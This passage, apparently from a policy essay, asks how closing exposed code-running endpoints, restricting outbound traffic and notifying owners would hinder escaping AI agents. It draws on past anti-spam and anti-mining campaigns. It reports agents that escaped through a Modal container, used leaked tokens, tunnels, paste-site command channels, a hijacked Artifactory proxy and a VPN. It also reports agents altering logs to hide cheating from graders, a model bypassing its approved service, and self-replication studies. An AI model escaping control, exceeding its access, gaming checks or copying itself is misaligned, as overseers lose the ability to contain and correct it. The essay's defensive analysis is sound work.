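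Quarantine did better than email in both studies. Losing the connection may not have been what persuaded people, because they could get it back immediately by filling in a form and pressing a button. About two thirds left quarantine that way, and 86% of those had fixed the problem even though the provider did not check first. For most of them, a warning they could not overlook may have been enough. However, 16% of the notified customers were unwilling to fix the problem because they did not want to change how they used the device.

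These results come from households. The same provider never quarantined its business customers, and businesses own many of the machines that matter most here, such as Ray clusters. A cloud company could hardly disconnect a hospital's server because one container interface was open. But it could block outside access to the exposed port, leave everything else running, and give the customer a button to reopen the port. That would keep the part of quarantine that seems to work, with much less risk to the customer's business.

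### The time-server clean-up

Time servers tell other computers the time. Many also used to answer a diagnostic command, "monlist", with a list of up to 600 computers that had recently contacted them. An attacker could send this short command with a victim's address forged as the sender, and the server would send the long reply to the victim. Cloudflare's *Technical Details Behind a 400Gbps NTP Amplification DDoS Attack* explains that a full list was 206 times as large as the request. In the February 2014 attack it describes, the attacker used 4,529 time servers to produce about 400 gigabits of traffic a second.

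*Exit from Hell?* (Kührer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the number of NTP servers answering the monlist command fell from 1,651,199 on 15 December 2013 to 126,080 on 24 February 2014. This 92.4% drop in ten weeks was far larger than any achieved in the email experiments. By June, the number had fallen to 87,463.

Besides publishing advice, the campaigners gave lists of vulnerable addresses to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers and at national response teams, and sent more as they found them. They also got Cisco, whose routers made up a large share of the vulnerable machines, to publish instructions. Some evidence suggests that the lists mattered more than the instructions. The campaigners did not send out lists of servers that answered only a less dangerous command, although the published instructions would have closed those too. The number of servers answering that command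 fell by 33.9%, and much of this fall must have come from servers that were on the lists because they also answered the more dangerous monlist command.

Closing the servers was also unusually easy. Hardly anybody needed to send the monlist command to a stranger's server, and switching it off did not affect the time service. A safer version of the software was available too. RIPE Labs reports that the developers had begun changing the software before operators noticed the first apparent attacks in late 2011.

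Internet providers had their own reasons to hurry, because the attacks filled their networks with traffic. At one regional network in Michigan, the attacks added about 2% to all traffic and increased what it paid for outside connections. Cloudflare also published a list of the 1,297 networks whose time servers had taken part in the February attack, which may have embarrassed some of them. Most importantly, the providers could act without waiting for the owners. Kührer and colleagues found 73 networks that each had more than 100 vulnerable servers, all of which disappeared from one scan to the next. The owners would not all have acted in the same few days, so those providers had probably started filtering the command.

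Kührer and colleagues cannot prove which of these mattered most. Attackers abused open DNS resolvers in the same way as time servers, and volunteers publicised the numbers of both, but after about a year the number of open resolvers had hardly fallen. Many were home routers, which are harder to update than professionally managed time servers, and a provider that blocked them might have interrupted its customers' internet access.

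As with the time servers, very few people need an unencrypted Docker interface that the whole internet can reach, so a cloud company could block port 2375 for everyone and make exceptions on request. Dial-up providers did something similar when they stopped customers from connecting to outside mail servers. A provider could not have filtered the July application this way, because to the network it looked like any other website. Providers would also feel less urgency than they did about the time servers, since an agent running scripts adds almost nothing to their traffic.

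### Government warning programmes

The results of notifying owners through official bodies depend heavily on how much effort those bodies make. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, reports sent through the US government's response team did no better than sending nothing, and the researchers suspect that the team never passed them on. A later campaign also used national response teams, this time to report DNS servers that let strangers change the records of other people's domains. After six months of repeated discussions with those teams, its researchers saw repairs on nearly 54% of the servers, though they had no control group.

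In 2023 CISA started a programme to warn organisations whose systems have flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. It reported sending 1,754 warnings that year, after which owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the devices (49%). CISA did not compare these owners with owners it had not warned, and some would have acted anyway. The 49% rate is still much higher than most mass mailings achieved, possibly because CISA's regional staff contact organisations individually, by telephone as well as email.

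CISA also has two powers that university researchers lack. Since 2021 it has been able to make an internet provider reveal who owns a vulnerable device, if the device is of a kind used in critical infrastructure. This would solve the WHOIS problem for some machines, though not for a student's notebook server. CISA can also give orders to federal civilian agencies. A 2023 directive gives them 14 days after a warning to take the management interfaces of routers, firewalls and similar equipment off the open internet or put proper access controls in front of them. A similar order could easily cover Docker interfaces and Ray dashboards, but only at those agencies.

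Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has long offered free warnings to organisations that sign up for them. In 2025 it began a pilot called Proactive Notifications, in which the security company Netcraft looks for outdated software on British networks and emails the owners without waiting for them to register. The emails have no attachments and do not ask for payment or personal information, which should help recipients tell them from phishing. This approach suits exposed endpoints better than a sign-up service, because an owner who has never thought about exposure is unlikely to have signed up.

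These programmes all take days or weeks to have an effect. OpenAI's agents had finished with the Modal application in about four days, so a warning would have helped only if somebody had sent it before they arrived.

### Kinds of pressure

Notifying owners is enough if they exposed the machine by mistake, can fix it, and don't want strangers using it. That probably describes most owners of exposed Docker interfaces. Notification will not persuade an owner who wants the machine open.

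Peer pressure works on organisations that care what others in the same business think of them. Network operators know each other and depend on each other to carry their traffic, so a public list of the worst networks can damage an operator's reputation. A cloud company might dislike appearing at the top of a monthly table of exposed Ray clusters. The table could name platforms without giving the addresses of individual machines, so that abusers couldn't use it to find targets. Most individual owners have no such reputation to protect. A research group with one forgotten notebook server would probably not appear in the table or know about it.

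A platform or internet provider has direct power over its customers through their contracts. The terms of service they agreed to usually let the company suspend an account that threatens other people. Unlike an outside researcher, the company does not need WHOIS to find the customer, and it can act without a court. But it has to be willing to act. Çetin and colleagues warn that quarantine will be hard to expand because internet providers have weak incentives, since they pay for the staff and deal with the complaints while most of the benefit goes to other networks.

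Liability is a fairly remote threat to the owner of an exposed endpoint. A victim would have to identify the owner and show that leaving out a login was careless and contributed to the loss. Showing that it contributed would be difficult even in the July case, since the agents could probably have got into Hugging Face without the container. If the owner lives abroad or has no money, suing them is hardly worth the trouble.

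### Who should bear the cost

Economists who write about accident law often argue that whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it. At first sight that is the owner, who can usually close an endpoint in minutes by changing a setting or adding a password. Only the owner, moreover, knows for certain whether the machine is open on purpose.

But owners can't easily fix a problem they don't know about, and some wouldn't know how to fix it even after a warning. Heavy penalties would mostly hit students, hobbyists and small firms, and might also discourage people from running useful public services. It would be fairer to hold owners responsible only if they ignored a clear warning. Those warnings would have to be more up to date than the one Easynet received, which was about a machine somebody had fixed a year earlier. They would also have to reach a person, which most of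 the reports to website owners did not.

The cloud platform is better placed to deliver that warning. If nobody answers, it can block a port or suspend an application, and one decision can cover thousands of customers.

If platforms were liable for whatever strangers did through a customer's application, their safest course would be to forbid all public code-running services, including well-run ones. Platforms also differ in how much they can see, and customers who dislike one company's rules can move to a laxer one. A more reasonable rule would require platforms to contact every customer whose application appears to run code without a login, and to close outside access if the customer did not confirm within, say, two weeks that it was intentional. This would not reach machines outside the cloud, such as Ollama servers on home connections, whose owners would have to be contacted by their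 internet providers.

Software makers could warn owners directly by having a program check at startup whether it is listening on a public address without a login, and display a plain warning if it is. No one would need to reach the owner through WHOIS or an abuse desk. This is a small burden for a company, but it is harder to justify making unpaid volunteers responsible for how strangers set up their software. A maker can do little about old installations that never update, and nothing about a custom application like the one on Modal.

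The strongest claim is against the AI developer whose agent did the harm. The developer chose to run the agent, expected to benefit from it, and could have contained it. If developers had to pay for victims' losses, they would have a reason to improve containment in general, including against leaked passwords and unknown software flaws, which closing endpoints would not affect. Only a few companies have agents as capable as those in July, while many thousands of people and organizations own exposed endpoints. The endpoint's owner may also be partly a victim, with logs to examine and a machine to rebuild.

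Making AI companies pay for the damage their agents cause has two weaknesses. First, someone has to work out whose agent it was, and Hugging Face did not yet know this when it published its account of the attack. If an agent runs on a downloadable model, the company that trained the model may have no connection with whoever launched the agent and no way to stop it. Criminals who use the same endpoints are even less likely to pay. Second, if owners and platforms knew that a rich AI company would always cover the damage, they would have less reason to close exposed endpoints.

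I think the developer should pay most of the damages when its own agent escapes, including the endpoint owner's costs, while platforms should have to ask their customers about open access. An owner who confirms that a service is meant to be public should take some responsibility for how it is run. Developers could also pay in advance for part of the scanning and the warnings. They would benefit directly, since each endpoint closed is one fewer for their agents to use. The work also costs little compared with investigating a break-in.

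## Limiting what an open endpoint can do

Some owners will respond to a warning by saying they want strangers to run code on their machines, and many have good reasons. *How Compiler Explorer Works in 2025* (2025) describes a website that compiles code that visitors type in any of 81 programming languages. The site mybinder.org starts a notebook server for anyone who opens a link, so a student can work through a lesson without installing anything. Free build services compile and test open-source software whose developers may be unable to pay for servers. Closing these endpoints to strangers would end the services.

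Requiring a login is less drastic but still turns some users away. 2i2c, a non-profit that runs notebook servers for research and teaching, can require a login on most of them. 2i2c's *Cryptnono for preventing cryptomining abuse* explains that a few stay open without one for reasons of equity and access.

People once defended open mail relays in a similar way, as a courtesy to neighbours with unreliable connections. That defence weakened once connections improved and travelling users could log in to their own mail servers, because hardly anyone still needed a stranger's relay. A relay also had to send messages to third parties, so its owner could not open it to everybody and still protect those third parties from spam. An online compiler only has to return a result to the person who submitted the code, so its owner can stop it from contacting anyone else and still offer almost the same service.

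### Blocking port 25

Internet providers used this approach on infected home computers, which sent spam by connecting directly to recipients' mail servers on port 25. Most households never need to do that, because their mail programs send messages through a mail company's server, which they can reach on a different port with a password. If the provider blocks outgoing connections to port 25, an infected computer stays infected but can no longer deliver spam directly.

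In June 2004 the American internet provider Comcast began blocking port 25 for customers whose connections were sending suspicious amounts of mail. Techdirt's *Comcast's Port Blocking Starting To Work* (2004) reports that spam from Comcast's network fell by 35% in about a month. eWeek's *Free and Open Port 25 Use Is Doomed* gives an earlier figure of 20%, but its writer had to guess which spam that figure covered.

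Comcast did not block the port for everyone. Haskins, in *Recent Spam-Fighting Developments*, writes that a blanket block causes endless trouble for customers who legitimately run their own mail servers. According to a mailing-list message quoted by Dan (2004), it would also have cost about $58 million, partly because some customers would have needed help changing their mail settings, at $9 per call.

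In 2005 the FTC and 35 partner agencies from more than 20 countries announced Operation Spam Zombies. They planned to write to more than 3,000 internet providers, urging them to block port 25 where possible, limit how fast customers could send mail, quarantine computers sending spam, and give customers plain advice and tools for removing the infection. BetaNews' *FTC Begins 'Operation Spam Zombies'* reported that the second phase, due to start that July, would identify infected machines and notify their networks. Nobody seems to have measured the campaign's effect.

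The best measurements come from Brazil, where telecom companies agreed to block port 25 on home and mobile connections by March 2013. According to CGI.br (2013), the country's Internet Steering Committee, Brazil had more than a million addresses in 2009 on a blocklist of addresses that had sent spam in the previous ten days. That was 17% of the total, more than any other country. By April 2013 it had fewer than 110,000, or 2%. Hoepers (2013), in *Port 25 Management in Brazil*, ranks the country 25th by May.

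These percentages imply that the whole list shrank only from about 6 million addresses to about 5.5 million, so Brazil's decline was not simply part of a worldwide one. They also suggest that spammers still had plenty of machines in other countries. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) reports that more than 90% of the spam leaving Brazil came from abroad and only passed through Brazilian home computers. The senders of that spam could look for other computers to pass it through.

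The agreement took years to reach. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) reports that even the companies' own technicians did not know what the block would break, and that people raised objections about customers' contracts and rights. Mail companies therefore had to move at least 90% of their users to the new port before the telecom companies blocked the old one. Some foreign networks were refusing traffic from whole blocks of Brazilian addresses, which gave the companies a reason to persist.

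Blocking the port left the computers infected. Ramasubramanian warned in *ISP port blocking practice* (2010) that they could still send spam through webmail or flood websites with traffic, and that direct spam would return as soon as a provider lifted the block. In *Port 25* (2005), the blocklist pioneer Dave Rand said that the parts of Comcast's network without the block sent more spam than the parts with it. He also agreed with another subscriber that malicious software had already begun sending spam through the providers' own mail servers.

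The block was simple because the abuse used one port that few households needed. An escaping agent mostly makes ordinary web requests, which use the same port as other web traffic. A code-running service therefore has to restrict which destinations its visitors' programs can contact, and usually only its owner knows which ones they need.

### Miners on free build services

A build service starts a new virtual machine whenever a developer changes a program, builds and tests the program there, and then shuts the machine down. Cryptocurrency miners realised they could put mining software into the build. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes how they used up one account's free allowance, registered another account and started again.

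The problem grew with the price of cryptocurrency. LayerCI, which ran such a service, notes in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. *Robbery on DevOps* (2022) found 1,974 cases of mining on 23 build services between 2014 and 2021, and estimates the miners' revenue at $20,000 a month. Although that revenue was small, the mining slowed builds for paying customers across the industry.

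The services responded in different ways:

- GitLab restricted its free builds in September 2020. From 17 May 2021 it also required new free users to verify a payment card with a one-dollar transaction.
- Microsoft stopped giving open-source projects free grants on Azure Pipelines in February 2021 and sent them to GitHub, which it also owns.
- Travis CI and the much smaller Sourcehut said they planned to end their free tiers.
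- GitHub (2021) kept its free service and reported spending thousands of hours on dozens of measures to detect and prevent abuse.

Sourcehut's founder, Drew DeVault, complained that attackers kept finding ways around each new measure (quoted in Willison, 2021). Some miners paid for accounts. An engineer at another service, CodeShip, told The Record that CodeShip's cheapest accounts cost much less than renting the same computing power from Amazon.

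Mining on GitHub continued after these changes. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* identified more than a thousand repositories used for mining. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* describes a group that created many accounts, each with 2,000 free minutes a month. Neither report shows whether mining became more or less common, so it is unclear how well the changes worked.

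Quotas would hinder an escaping agent less than they hinder miners, because the agent needs far less processor time. Three or four accounts with GitHub's free allowance would have covered the roughly four days that OpenAI's agents used the Modal container, even if the container had run continuously. The card check is more promising, though an agent could use an exposed credential to get into an account that somebody else has already verified.

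### Restricting outbound traffic

Blocking all outbound traffic limits an intruder the most. Visitors can still run programs and see the output, but they can't use the machine as a proxy or send requests with leaked keys. An escaping agent can usually run programs in its own sandbox, so such an endpoint offers it almost nothing new.

The block affects some honest users more than others. Someone testing a few lines of code on an online compiler may never notice it. A notebook user may be unable to download a dataset or install a package, unless the owner puts the common ones on the machine beforehand.

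As a compromise, operators can allow outbound connections only to a short list of destinations. In *Bitcoin mining (abuse/security)*, a discussion on Jupyter's forum, one participant strongly recommends listing permitted domain names and making it easy for users to request more. Blocking known mining sites one at a time never ends, because miners move to new ones.

Restricting ports is less effective, because an agent could move its traffic to a permitted port, as a mybinder.org user did in *Capnproto connection timed out*. When his notebook could not contact his own server, he looked up the permitted ports and got the connection working by moving the server's traffic to the one reserved for the code-sharing tool git.

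Hosting companies already offer these controls. Modal's *Networking and security* describes settings that block all of a sandbox's network access or limit it to certain addresses or domains. But owners have to know they need these settings. According to E2B's *Internet access*, every sandbox on that hosting service can reach the whole internet by default.

Some allowlists only work if the program follows its network settings. *Networking*, documentation from the hosting company Union, warns that hostile code can bypass the company's allowlist by ignoring the settings that direct traffic through a filter. It recommends blocking the network entirely for untrusted code and copying in any data the code needs beforehand. The filter has to run outside the container to restrict agents like OpenAI's, which had root access inside the Modal container and could have changed any filter running there.

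### Lifetimes, caps and accounts

If a service deletes the container after each submission, an intruder loses any tools, files or open shell left inside it. This doesn't inconvenience compiler users, but notebook users may lose their work if they take a long break.

Limiting how long a sandbox can run is a weak control if it still has open network access. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes that kept its commands on public services, so when one sandbox disappeared, the next could fetch them and continue.

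Limits on processor time, memory and bandwidth make a service less attractive to miners and stop one visitor from slowing it down for everyone. The programmer Julia Evans, quoted by Willison (2023), ends each visitor's program after one second and runs it on a machine with a very small processor, no network access and no sensitive data. She describes her approach as 20% sandboxing and 80% making the machine not worth breaking into. A one-second limit suits small demonstrations but would make most data analysis impossible.

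mybinder.org has to allow longer sessions. According to its *Usage guidelines*, it limits each session's outgoing traffic to about one megabit a second, automatically kills mining programs, and restricts launches from most cloud providers. It also stops port scans, partly because the company that hosts its servers forbids them, as 2i2c's *Combating tcp scanning on mybinder.org with the tcpflowkiller* explains.

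At one megabit a second, the 731-megabyte file that OpenAI's agents took would need more than an hour and a half to send, but a password or a command would take a fraction of a second. Limiting the number of submissions would not have helped much either, because the roughly 17,600 recovered actions average fewer than three a minute over the whole campaign, and a class of students could easily submit programs faster than that.

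A monthly spending cap protects the owner from a huge bill. But if the cap covers the whole service, one abuser can use it up and lock everyone else out until the next month.

Accounts let an owner ban abusers and give investigators a lead. Requiring a payment card or a university address makes new accounts harder to get, but it excludes people who have neither. An owner can exclude fewer people by asking for identification only from users who want network access. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* describes a similar arrangement, in which default limits on outbound traffic depend on the customer's tier. A notebook service could let anonymous visitors run code without network access and let identified users reach a list of permitted sites.

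### Keeping logs

Logs can show what an intruder did, although they do not stop the intrusion. Hugging Face recovered such logs from the Modal container and, according to the account Schneier quotes, deciphered most of the encrypted payloads with GLM-5.2, an openly available model. Those logs would probably have been lost if the application had deleted its container after every submission.

A service with short-lived containers therefore needs to keep its records outside the containers, and visitors' code should not be able to reach those records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs during evaluations to hide their cheating from automated graders. They did not manage to change the logs that the graders saw.

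Full logging can intrude on honest users' privacy, since a log may contain a student's unfinished work or a researcher's data. Recording only the time, destination and size of each connection, and deleting the records after a few months, would be less intrusive and would still show that a code-testing service had started contacting paste sites.

### The July endpoint with these controls

Restricting outbound traffic, as Modal advises, would probably have caused few problems for the July application. A service that only runs programs and returns results can usually work offline if its owner installs the necessary software beforehand.

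The table applies three of the controls to what the agents are known to have done from the container. The last column assumes that the network stays open.

| What the agents did | No outbound traffic | Package sites only | New container for each submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried other services with leaked keys | Stopped | Stopped | Still possible |
| Forwarded requests through tunnels | Stopped | Stopped | Possible for short periods |
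| Returned results through paste sites and webhooks | Stopped | Stopped | Still possible |
| Published results on Hugging Face | Stopped | Stopped, unless Hugging Face is on the list | Still possible |
| Downloaded the 731-megabyte file | Stopped | Stopped, unless Hugging Face is on the list | Possible if it finished in time |
| Joined Hugging Face's VPN | Stopped | Stopped | Much harder |

Using a new container for each submission would have left the agents about as limited as they were on the morning of 9 July, when they could run only one command per submission. They could still have sent most of their web requests, because one command can start a long script. But the VPN needed a machine that kept running. The agents installed it at 22:59 on 12 July and downloaded source code through it at 00:50, nearly two hours later. If each container had lasted only ten minutes, they would have had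 to rejoin the VPN repeatedly, which would have given Hugging Face more chances to notice.

Caps on processing, or a login that accepted the key the agents already had, would have made little difference to any of these uses. Blocking outbound traffic would have been by far the most useful control, although the agents would still have had their slower route through Artifactory.

### When an allowed site becomes a way out

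The agents turned Artifactory, a permitted package store, into a proxy, which also shows why allowing a short list of destinations is weaker than blocking all of them. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws the general lesson that a program that takes over a permitted service can reach everything that service can reach. The table's "package sites only" entries therefore assume that nobody finds a similar flaw in those sites.

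GitLab recommends letting a package store contact only the sites it gets packages from, and blocking functions that aren't needed to install packages, such as the administrator's controls. The first measure would have greatly reduced what the agents gained by making Artifactory fetch addresses they chose. GitLab also suggests securing the store as if it faced the open internet and watching for unusual traffic, which should be fairly easy to spot because package downloads are so repetitive.

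An agent may not need a flaw if the permitted site accepts uploads. The owner of a machine-learning notebook might well permit Hugging Face, for example, so that the notebook can download models. Agents could then still use a public dataset there as a command channel, as the July agents did, or set up the kind of proxy that other OpenAI agents built there in May.

Blocking uploads while allowing downloads would help, but a request for a page can itself carry a message. OpenAI found that agents in training had learned to leave notes for each other in shared systems. Its example is a message written into a web address that a shared index page then displays. The owner of an anonymous service can avoid the problem by copying popular models and datasets onto its own servers and blocking everything else.

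## How far the supply would have to fall

Safer defaults, scanning, warnings and limits on outbound traffic would leave fewer endpoints that an escaping agent could use. The number of agents this would stop depends on how many endpoints remain, how many places an agent can try, and what it can use instead. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the round numbers of endpoints here are illustrations, not estimates.

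### Arrivals and lifetimes

When the number of exposed endpoints is steady, it equals the number that open each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay open. If 1,000 open each day and stay open for 30 days on average, 30,000 are open at any time. Safer defaults reduce the number that open each day, while scanning and notification shorten the time they stay open. Halving both would leave 7,500 endpoints open at any time.

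A single clean-up would have only a temporary effect. If campaigners closed all 30,000 endpoints in one day and then stopped, owners would open another 1,000 the next day, and the total would be back above 15,000 within about three weeks. Growth would also make the campaign harder. Censys' count of exposed AI tools rose by about 60% in nine months. If the number of new endpoints per day rose by the same percentage, their average lifetime would have to fall from 30 days to under 19 just to keep the total at 30,000.

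Endpoints that owners close and later reopen also count as arrivals. In a mailing-list discussion among European network operators, RIPE's *Re* (1998), Markus Stumpf of SpaceNet expected ordinary workstations that ran open mail servers to follow this pattern. He wrote that unqualified users often maintained these machines and would undo the administrators' work with their next update.

An average lifetime can also be misleading. Suppose that 900 of each day's 1,000 new endpoints close after one day and the other 100 stay open for 291 days. The average is still 30 days, but the long-lived endpoints make up 29,100 of the 30,000 open at any time. If warnings led owners to close those after 30 days, the total would fall to 3,900. The 900 that last only a day would remain, because no warning could reach their owners in time, and a day is long enough for an agent that only needs to send some requests.

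### Finding one open machine

Suppose a share p of the machines an agent could try are open, and the agent tries k of them. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The agent's chance of finding at least one open machine is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of machines that are open | Chance of success in 5,000 tries | Chance of success in 500,000 tries |
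|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 99% |

Closing 99% of the open machines would cut the share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. An agent's chance of success in 5,000 tries would drop from 99% to 5%, but 500,000 tries would bring it back to 99%. At one try a second, 5,000 tries take less than an hour and a half, and 500,000 take nearly six days.

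When p is small, the chance depends almost entirely on p multiplied by k. Making open machines ten times rarer therefore helps about as much as restricting an agent's outbound traffic so that it gets a tenth as many tries. An AI developer can restrict its own agents' traffic without anyone else's cooperation.

The protection gained from having fewer exposed machines depends on how many addresses an agent can try. For example, about 500 Docker interfaces are exposed among 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, or roughly one address in 8 million. An agent limited to one random try a second would need about three months on average to find one. With an unrestricted connection it could try every address in under an hour, and with a Shodan account it could look up a list. When a search index can identify a product, reducing the number of open machines gives little protection until almost none are left.

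The formula treats every try as an independent random draw, which is wrong in several ways. Machines often come in groups with the same settings, because one company set them all up or their owners followed the same installation guide. If the 5,000 machines consisted of 50 groups of 100, and each group was either entirely open or entirely closed, the agent would have only 50 separate chances. If each group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open, the agent's chance of success would be about 5%, not 99%.

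Agents also search for particular things. The July application carried the name of CyberGym, so the agents may well have found it while researching their tasks. Agents are much more likely to find an application like that than they would be if they searched the internet at random.

The agents in July shared what they found, so k has to count the whole group's tries. But agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so many of their tries may be repeats. Wijk and colleagues quote the reasoning of one coordinating agent, which saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the message board and began assigning work to other agents.

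### One machine against volume

People made a similar objection to the campaign against open relays almost as soon as it began. In the 1998 discussion on RIPE's list, John Martin doubted that reducing the number of relays would do much about spam, because "it only takes one" and new ones were appearing daily. Piet Beertema replied that a significant reduction would deprive spammers of relays and so reduce spam, though he admitted he might be too optimistic.

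Beertema had the better argument about relays, because a spammer has to send a great many messages. Suppose a spammer wants to send 10 million a day and each relay delivers 50,000 before blocklists make it useless. The spammer needs 200 fresh relays every day. If only 20 are available, the spammer can send just a million messages, so closing nine tenths of the relays removes nine tenths of what they can carry. (Spammers later made up the difference with infected home computers.)

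Martin's objection is much stronger when applied to an escaping agent. If a clean-up cut the share of open machines from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, an agent with 5,000 tries would still have a 99% chance of finding one. One open machine was enough in July, even though the container on Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, according to the summary that Schneier quotes.

### What an agent could use instead

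Leaked passwords and keys are probably the most plentiful substitute, and many of them keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of a set of leaked credentials that all worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked when retested in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those still working in January 2025 had stopped working a year later.

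GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, about 78,000 a day and 34% more than the year before. The number rose partly because more people are writing code, and over half of that year's active developers published code there for the first time. The number of leaked secrets for AI services grew faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. GitGuardian also reports that code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate.

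Most of these secrets would not give an agent a computer. Some never worked or have expired, and many give access only to a mailing service or a database. But even a small fraction of 28 million is large compared with the roughly 500 exposed Docker interfaces.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys for 14 popular services on live websites. They had been exposed for 12 months on average. About half were gone within two weeks of the researchers reporting them, a better result than most campaigns to notify the owners of exposed machines have achieved. But if new keys kept appearing at the old rate and nobody sent more warnings, half of that drop would be reversed in about eight months.

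Free services are another substitute, and agents already look for them even without any plan to escape. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5 through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. After noting that the scorer checked only the output, the model searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Wiblin thinks compute limits were the main reason a model might have run unapproved agents in mid-2026, since developers routinely impose such limits.

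Free accounts are not always easy for an agent to get. In July, agents tried to register at Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen no successful registration. The agents got in anyway by using the leaked tokens. Making registration harder therefore does little to keep agents out of a service if its users' existing tokens are public.

Renting a server is cheap. Air and colleagues give prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s, so the single A100 that ran their 27-billion-weight model would cost about $700 to $1,450 a month. A small server without a GPU costs far less. The obstacles for an agent are getting a means of payment and passing the hosting company's checks. If it steals money or a payment card, the price will hardly matter.

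A capable agent can also break into machines their owners thought were closed. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used a language model to choose each attack. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In seven days, it gained elevated control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published security advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended.

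The researchers gave every machine a common weakness, so the experiment measures how well the worm exploits weaknesses, not how often real networks have them. But the worm's model was small enough to run on one GPU, and in July OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. This seems to me the most serious objection to relying on a clean-up, because endpoints without a login matter most to agents that can't get past one, and fewer agents will have that limitation as models improve.

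### A relay, many footholds or a GPU

How far the supply has to fall also depends on what the agent needs a machine for. If it needs one relay for an afternoon, closing endpoints will reliably stop it only if almost all of them are closed, unless something else limits how many it can try.

An agent needs more compute to keep running after people start removing it. It could spread over many machines, so that losing one doesn't stop it. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the worm ran its model on the computers with GPUs, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those computers. The weaker devices were therefore useful as footholds only while some machine with a GPU was responding.

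A partial clean-up can be enough to stop a population of copies from spreading. The population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Suppose a third of attempts to take over a suitable machine succeed. Each copy then has to find, on average, more than three suitable machines in its lifetime. If copies last ten days and find one every two days, each makes five attempts and leaves about 1.7 successors, so the population grows. If closing exposed machines means that copies find one only every five days, each makes two attempts and leaves about 0.7 successors, so the population dies out. This 60% cut in supply stops the population from spreading, but it would barely hinder an agent looking for a single relay.

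Intruders can also keep their access through saved keys and code, without leaving a program running. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model gained administrator control of Artifactory on 19 July with key material and token-forging code that the earlier agents had left in a part of its cache anyone could read. They could then make new administrator tokens at any time, so removing the intruders' programs would not have shut them out unless the keys were also replaced.

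A copy of the model needs the most compute. The first experiments on self-replication mostly did not address where the machine would come from. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether a system could copy its program and weights onto a machine it could already access. Air and colleagues report that one 32-billion-weight model did this in 70% of attempts.

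*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a cluster where they could see that the number of their own copies was falling and that someone intended to shut them down. An agent succeeded if it started at least one new copy. For downloadable models, the researchers provided four A800 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. For models that companies keep on their own servers, a copy was only the agent's program and settings, and it kept calling the company's model over the network. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a similar scenario, in which an automatic process regularly shuts down services to recover resources.

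The second kind of copy needs only an ordinary machine and a working key for the AI service. More than a million such keys leaked last year. The model's developer can stop the copy by cancelling the key or blocking the account, but must first notice it among its ordinary customers.

Air and colleagues made their agents break into the target as well. Their success rates leave out runs where the model refused. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of a downloadable model in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The 27-billion-weight model copied itself in 33% of runs. From a single prompt, it also spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking in through a different flaw each time.

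The researchers built the vulnerable websites, left out the defences a company would normally have, and told the agent which machine to attack. They think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If so, closing exposed Ray clusters would hinder self-hosted copies more than closing the same number of ordinary endpoints would hinder agents that need a relay. Suitable machines are fairly scarce, and the substitutes are not cheap.

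It is less clear how many agents would try. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, although the ability it measured had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to take a smaller step, starting a minimal "rogue deployment", which is a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a group would need no outside machine if it ran on the company's own computers.

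### Delay, noise and detection

The search formula leaves out the chance that someone notices the agent searching. Suppose each try has a small chance d of setting off an alarm that leads someone to stop the agent. The chance that it finds an open machine first is then roughly p/(p + d). If d is 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 machines are open, the agent finds one before it is stopped about 91% of the time. If a clean-up leaves only 1 in 100,000 open, that falls to about 9%. Without detection, the agent could make up for the clean-up with a hundred times as many tries, but here every extra try risks setting off an alarm.

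Honeypots, or decoy endpoints, improve these odds further, and they become more useful as real endpoints get rarer. If there are 500 real endpoints and 500 decoys that look the same, the first one an agent seems to break into will be a decoy half the time. If 450 of the real ones are closed, it will be a decoy ten times out of eleven. The decoy's operator would still have to recognise the visitor as an escaped agent and know whom to tell.

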